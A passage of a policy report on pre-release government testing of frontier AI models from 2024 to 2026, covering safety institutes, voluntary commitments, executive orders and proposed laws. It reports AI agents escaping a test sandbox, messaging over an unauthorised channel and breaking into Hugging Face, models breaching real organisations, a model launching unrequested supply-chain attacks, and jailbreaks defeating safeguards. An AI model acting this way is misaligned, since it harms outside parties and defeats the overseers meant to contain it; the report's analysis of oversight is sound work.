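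|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences mean little. On the American cybersecurity test, the upgraded model solved 13 challenges and its best rival solved 14. With only 40 challenges, the standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points, so a one-challenge difference is too small to show which model was better at hacking.

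In biology, the model did much worse than human experts on most of the American multiple-choice questions. When the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings.

US AISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's model with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers used both public jailbreaks and some they had written themselves, and could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST added that this matched earlier research on other AI systems.

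Anthropic received the initial findings before release and could have strengthened the safeguards, postponed the launch or gone ahead unchanged. NIST's summary does not mention any change Anthropic made in response. The public learned about the weak safeguards four weeks after the model went on sale, too late for publicity to influence the decision to release it.

After the test, the institutes gave advice. They did not approve the model or clear it by giving a favourable opinion, and they warned readers not to treat the findings as an indication of whether it was "safe or appropriate for release". Dunlop's committee, by contrast, had given drug companies a yes or no answer.

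The warning was sensible because the testers could establish so little. They had examined a pre-deployment version, and an updated version might behave differently. They also expected that users, with more time, would find better ways to improve the model's performance and defeat its safeguards. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that covered the same capabilities but not safeguards.

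### Checking companies against their promises

The most thorough study of the White House commitments came from Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, the last of which, Apple, joined in July 2024. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

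The companies scored just over 50 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The original seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe.

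A zero here does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the study is a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores are equally weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products got full marks.

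The low score for sharing information with government is more informative about pre-deployment review. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, for their agreements with US AISI. Seventeen months after the first commitments, the researchers found no public evidence that any of the other 14 companies had a comparable arrangement with the American government.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review that relied on the companies' own answers. Six of the seven original signatories replied. They had made progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

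Even a promise that a company kept may not have changed its behaviour. In Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI promised to produce a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), released just before that summit, pointed to a framework that the company had published in December 2023, five months before it made the promise.

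Reporting became less regular in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an experimental model and published its safety results about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

Neither company clearly broke the White House commitments. The commitments set no deadline for reports, and the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already released, so a company that merely caught up with its rivals had promised nothing about its new model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, which covered companies that were catching up but still left out less powerful releases. A report published three weeks after launch is too late to help anyone outside the company argue for a delay.

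### Testing without power over release

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that none of this amounted to proper oversight. UK AISI usually had to send questions to a model through the developer's interface and could not inspect the training data. The developer might then change the model before using it in a product, and the product's safety would depend on who used it and how. Above all, the testers could not block a release or impose conditions on it. The institute concluded that testing "is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

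*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a later report from the same organisation, compared AI with medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It found that voluntary schemes in such industries were no substitute for regulators with enforcement powers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was right about the AI arrangements but went too far in saying that only a statute can make testing meaningful. Britain's voluntary drugs committee had kept drugs off the market without one. The AI institutes lacked a promise from the companies to wait for their verdict, which would have been simpler than a statute. They also could not give a verdict, because their tests could measure some of a model's abilities but could not establish that it was safe.

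The institutes described a more modest job. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, UK AISI explained that it wanted to learn what the most powerful models could do and keep that knowledge up to date. It wrote that the companies were "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models", and repeated the point while asking developers to contribute to international testing. NIST also presented its assessments as a way to improve the science of testing and help governments keep ahead of the risks.

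By that standard, the joint test was a reasonable start, but politicians had encouraged people to expect more. In a press release after Bletchley, the UK government announced a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to companies. Sunak later told The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". In 2024 outside testers were also examining the models, but the companies still decided whether they were safe enough to release.

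### New names and narrower missions

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its earlier tests had covered AI's effects on society as well as these dangers. The institute kept testing models before release, but ministers had still not given it the statutory footing they had promised.

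The American institute changed more. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, and CAISI had renegotiated both by May 2026.

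## Voluntary government review of AI models in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that posed the kind of national-security risk CAISI had been told to look for. It could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human direction. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in software. When the company planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government.

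The Trump administration had until then mostly left AI companies alone. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had held two meetings about Mythos and similar models the week before, one with technology companies and one with their trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments used. A developer that refused the tests would presumably have lost its government customers.

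### The May agreements

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. With the renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, five leading American developers now had agreements with CAISI. The announcement did not mention Meta.

The agreements let government scientists evaluate a model before its public release, test it again afterward and do related research. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and some tests can take place in classified settings, where testers can use secret questions.

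CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not name the models, give any results, or say how many of the evaluations took place before launch. By contrast, British ministers had told Parliament how many medicines Dunlop's committee rejected.

The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer decides what to do about a bad result. As in 2024, the announcement mentions no promise by developers to wait for the testers to finish.

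### The order of 2 June

Some of the officials drafting an executive order on AI had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, though the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. President Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

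The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer would first ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would consult other officials and then decide, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would together choose these partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

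The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. It also has no default rule for what happens if the government does not decide in time. It does not need one, because it does not require the government to reach a decision or make release depend on one.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Formally, the order therefore created a voluntary process closer to notification than to approval.

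The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under the May agreements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that Anthropic had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons.

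### Pressure without a rule

By the end of June, officials were acting as if they had the power that the order disclaimed. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said that it did not want this to become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access later. Anthropic said the same day that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release its Mythos 5 model to a few approved organisations. The administration had already revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

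The foundation called this a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, later wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only". Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The critics are right that a company is working under something very like premarket approval if it can supply its product only to customers whom officials have vetted. The cause of that restriction is less clear. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says that the government used the order's voluntary system to shape the terms of both releases. But officials did not finish designing that system until August, and the order expressly gave them no power to license models.

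The pressure must have come from somewhere else. Stratfor describes the administration's moves as limits on export as well as release, and the Commerce Department administers export controls, so the companies may have feared a legal penalty. They also had government business to protect. The pressure, whatever its source, was much stronger than anything the AI institutes could apply in 2024. But it depended on what officials wanted from a given company that week, and another developer could not have worked out from these cases what it would have to do.

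### Harm during testing

The May agreements and the June order both treated release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software, did serious damage during a test. While OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills, they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

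In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after an investigation that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of tests. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised in Australia for unauthorised access to Medicare statistics and for being slow to report it.

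The order's 30-day review of a finished model would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the review period starts 30 days before a planned release and the order does not cover a company's own experiments before then. American AI review had no equivalent of the British drugs committee's check before clinical trials, so a developer could test a capable agent without seeking approval.

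In October NIST, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The practices address agents that act without instruction and get around an operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and telling the government. The advice is sensible and addresses the right stage of development, but it is voluntary, like the other measures.

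### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, with these breaches still in the news, the White House said it had completed the framework by the order's deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

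The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not respond to repeated requests from CBS News in September, so the reasons for the secrecy are partly guesswork. There is a good argument for classifying the benchmarking process, as the order requires. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills worried the NSA most. That argument hardly applies to the rest of the framework, which was expected to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders. The order did not require officials to publish any of the framework, and they chose not to.

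Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, as CBS News pointed out. Publicity therefore does not put pressure on companies, even the weak pressure of Kenneth Robinson's threat to name those that ignored the British drugs committee.

Secrecy also favoured the companies that officials had invited, because a small developer could hardly volunteer for a process whose terms it was not allowed to read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* on 9 September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

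Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued. The government responded promptly with 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed the framework only "very partly". He also described the framework as a means of evaluating which models "can be released". That goes further than the order does, although it was an understandable description after the events of June. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that nobody outside the process could say which models it covered.

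CAISI also disclosed less after June, when the administration restricted its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo relayed. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described CAISI, by then under its new name, as a tiny office with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

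Two former officials told the agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it difficult to notice softened findings without published reports.

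### GPT-6 Astra and the British testers

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with selected organisations. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News.

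Astra is the best candidate for a success of voluntary review in 2026, because OpenAI submitted a dangerous model and then released it with restrictions. But OpenAI had said in early August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and its own framework already called for stronger safeguards at that point. Neither OpenAI nor the government said what the review had changed. The review may have tightened the restrictions or confirmed OpenAI's existing plan.

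UK AISI had also tested Astra before its release, and some of its findings became public on 28 September, when The Next Web reported them. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people will later install. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside its assigned task.

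The figure suggests that a more capable model had become more likely to exceed its instructions, the same problem that had occurred at Hugging Face. It does not measure the chance that a customer's copy will attack somebody, because the whole test was a simulation and ordinary users get Astra only with its safeguards. The public learned of the figure 25 days after the release began, a delay only slightly shorter than that for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results in 2024. OpenAI may have seen the British results much earlier, but its customers could not consider them when deciding whether to start using the model.

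British access to American models had become disputed. American officials reportedly asked developers to withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, then reportedly reversed their position in October. The question was harder to settle because the framework was unpublished. Axios noted in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a "trusted partner", and in mid-October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

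The US government had a plausible interest in limiting who handled a model with Astra's hacking skills. But UK AISI had far more money than CAISI and was still publishing some results. If every developer had held its models back, there might have been no public government findings on Astra. Altman told Axios that working closely with the institutes in both countries would become more important as models improved.

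### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the British findings appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to a Reuters summary of the Journal's report, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in OpenAI's internal tests.

This was the clearest case in 2026 of a test result stopping a release, and the developer itself ran the test and made the decision. The case is some evidence that a company will hold back a valuable product because of its own safety results, which sceptics of self-regulation tend to doubt.

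It is weaker evidence that companies can do this unsupervised. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining the Hugging Face intrusion, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and other AI companies over the risks of their products. Another incident would have been very damaging. A developer that had had fewer problems that year, or whose competitor was a few weeks ahead, might have judged the same test results more leniently. The threat of government review may also have had some influence, but nothing in the reports shows that it did.

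### The accord of 29 September

The next day, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Microsoft, which had an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies pledged to monitor what their systems could do and whether the systems followed human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

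Companies helped prepare the text. According to a Semafor report cited by ASPI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated the draft after discussing regulation with the Speaker of the House, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The industry seems to have been trying to prevent a law, and if so, it quickly got what it wanted. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules, and that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had removed much of the threat of legislation on the day he collected the signatures, though some members of Congress later introduced bills for compulsory review.

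The accord relies on auditors hired by the companies, so it is closer to certification than to government review. But nobody has agreed on which tests a safe frontier model must pass. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to make sure that test results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Discussing agents that work together, Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. Such agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion.

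NPR also found that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued in November that the audit clause had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for access and fees has reason to soften its criticism.

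The first deadlines came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

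## Turning AI review into law, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI models, while Congress had only bills and drafts. The enacted laws require developers to disclose a good deal, but none requires an official to approve a model before its release. Several federal proposals would let someone stop a release, but only one would create full premarket approval.

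### Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

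A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks, normally by the day the model reaches the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta gained much less by refusing than it would have as a free rider under an interim scheme, because the Act still bound it and it had to show compliance another way.

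The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers let it block a model, but a launch goes ahead unless the Commission acts. A recall is also of little use once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

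California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is strictest on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require an audit. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

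New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also a disclosure law. It follows California's closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest New York came to a legal basis for stopping a launch, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

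Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A congressional summary groups it with the California and New York laws as statutes that deal with disclosure, outside audits or incident reports rather than approval.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for voluntary certification. Private bodies would assess a developer's safety work, and a certified developer would have some protection if an injured person sued. Liability has been a weak incentive in most of the earlier schemes, so the bill would have been an unusual test of it.

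### Who could stop a release

The federal proposals differ most over who could block a model and what happens if that person stays silent.

| Law or proposal | Models covered | Outside review | Who could block a model, and why | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, for the heavier duties | None required by the Act | European Commission, for breaches or serious systemic risk | Release goes ahead |
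| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | None required | Nobody | Release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | National Security Agency, for up to 60 days before release | The agency, through its recommendations on cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Ongoing, by licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
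| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the biggest developers | Regular, by registered evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks, for near-term catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | Under negotiation | The government, for models it judges unsafe | No text published |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced models that meet technical criteria | A new federal department, before release | The department, by withholding authorisation | Release must wait |

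In five of the seven rows, an official who does nothing has in effect said yes.

The exception is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Companies would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute an advanced model, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also pause work on certain advanced models and permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders argues that it is reckless to keep building something that leading experts say nobody can control. The Trump administration objects that the United States would lose ground to its competitors. The bill calls for international agreements to address this concern.

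The ban may reach closer to existing systems than its name implies. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation as one of the ban's criteria for superintelligence. OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face in July. Another criterion is the ability to speed up AI research. The ban's reach therefore depends heavily on how many of the criteria a model would have to meet.

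Anthropic has privately shared a much narrower draft bill with members of Congress. It would let the government halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that its developer could no longer control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

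Requiring the government to go to court protects a developer from officials who act on a hunch or a grudge. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which may know much less about the model than the company does. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement, because its draft would make it much harder for officials to intervene as they did in the summer of 2026, when they revoked public access to one of its models and decided who could use another. But the draft would also bind Anthropic to outside evaluation and incident reporting.

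Senate negotiators were considering a stronger power in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that developers would have a legal duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models without first going to court, and the developer would have to sue to challenge the decision. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still arguing about how much power officials should have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

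### Sixty days under the American AI Security Act

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, made the clearest proposal for compulsory government review. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, according to MeriTalk.

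The time limit applies to the NSA's review and does not cap the developer's total wait. Suppose a company submits a finished model on day 0, and on day 28 the NSA's testers find that it can plan attacks on electricity networks. They need more time to learn how easily an ordinary user could get this help, so the agency extends the review deadline from day 30 to day 60. On day 50 it recommends stronger safeguards and a restricted version for vetted customers. The company needs three weeks to build these, so it cannot release the model before day 71, even though the agency finished ten days early.

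If the testers are still working when day 60 ends, the company may deploy the model the next day, even if the results so far look bad. The bill permits deployment when the government misses its deadline.

This is the same default rule as in the 1938 drug law, including the 60 days. Frances Kelsey could still hold up thalidomide because the clock restarted when she found the application incomplete. The NSA would be less able to do that, since New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a single extension. It would help if the Commerce Department's regulations let the agency reject an incomplete submission before the clock starts.

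The rule protects developers from an agency that blocks a model by ignoring it, but it may also make reviewers defensive. An understaffed agency could issue a sweeping list of recommendations on day 59 that nobody can carry out, which would have much the same effect as a refusal.

Sixty days is also long by the industry's standards. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If the NSA had taken the full sixty days, OpenAI would have had to submit the second model by 1 September, before it released the first. Submitting that early would have been inconvenient for OpenAI but arguably useful, because OpenAI later shelved the second model based on its own tests.

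Gottheimer uses a version of the free-rider argument to support compulsory review. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he said Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed that good actors would work with the government, but nobody could trust that this would always be the norm. He also thinks that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviewers. He is right about classified threats, but the NSA is an intelligence agency, and outsiders would need a good deal of published evidence to judge its performance.

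Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test before release. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a powerful system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. It covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it might well not have applied to the intrusion that prompted it.

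### Private verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model as well as its release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June that would have required safety frameworks and outside audits. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

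The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time they deploy it. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

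An auditor could pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework, but the verifier is supposed to notice the weakness. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting 45 days and a final order lasting 90, so a model could stay blocked for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding to renew the order. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Other federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds. Like Anthropic's draft, the bill would thus add a formal power while removing some of the informal power the administration used in June.

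The bill is more open than the White House's unpublished framework. The public would see the safety frameworks, redacted audit reports and a register of large developers, and Congress would receive every emergency order.

Its safety standard is much looser than the elaborate procedure suggests. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A developer that expects its model to speed up the search for new medicines could claim benefits large enough to justify almost any risk, and a verifier would have trouble disproving the claim.

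The thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are also flawed. Officials may raise the limits on computing power, revenue and spending, and they must consider how efficient training has become. More efficient training lets a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing power limit, but the bill doesn't let officials lower it.

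Supporters like that Congress would not have to choose a testing method. Fathom, a group that advocates this kind of market, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with a technology that moves faster than legislation. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the verifiers would draw on the industry's own specialists, and that the Commerce Department would intervene only in an emergency.

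Competition can also make verifiers more lenient, because developers choose and pay them. To counter this, the bill would require a verifier to show that it was independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. That gives verifiers good reason to record their doubts. Before a disaster, though, an official would have to detect a bad assessment without a settled test for a good one.

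The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It argued that the blueprint's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write licensing rules for verifiers, but even if they meet that deadline, there could be very few competent verifiers to license.

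Some proposals would have funded government testing instead. The Great American AI Act would have made CAISI permanent and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's 2026 budget. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have put CAISI's evaluation agreements into law but kept them voluntary, so developers could still have declined, and CAISI would have had no power to block a release.

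### A federal floor or a ceiling

Most of the federal debate has been about whether a national law should override state laws. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override them.

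Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued that fifty sets of rules would put American companies behind China. Developers have a commercial reason to agree, because one federal standard is cheaper to meet and may be weaker. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to drop it.

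The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But the institute wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. This is a practical concern because a large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its framework and arrange its first audit. Britain's voluntary drugs committee, by contrast, kept working until the day licensing began.

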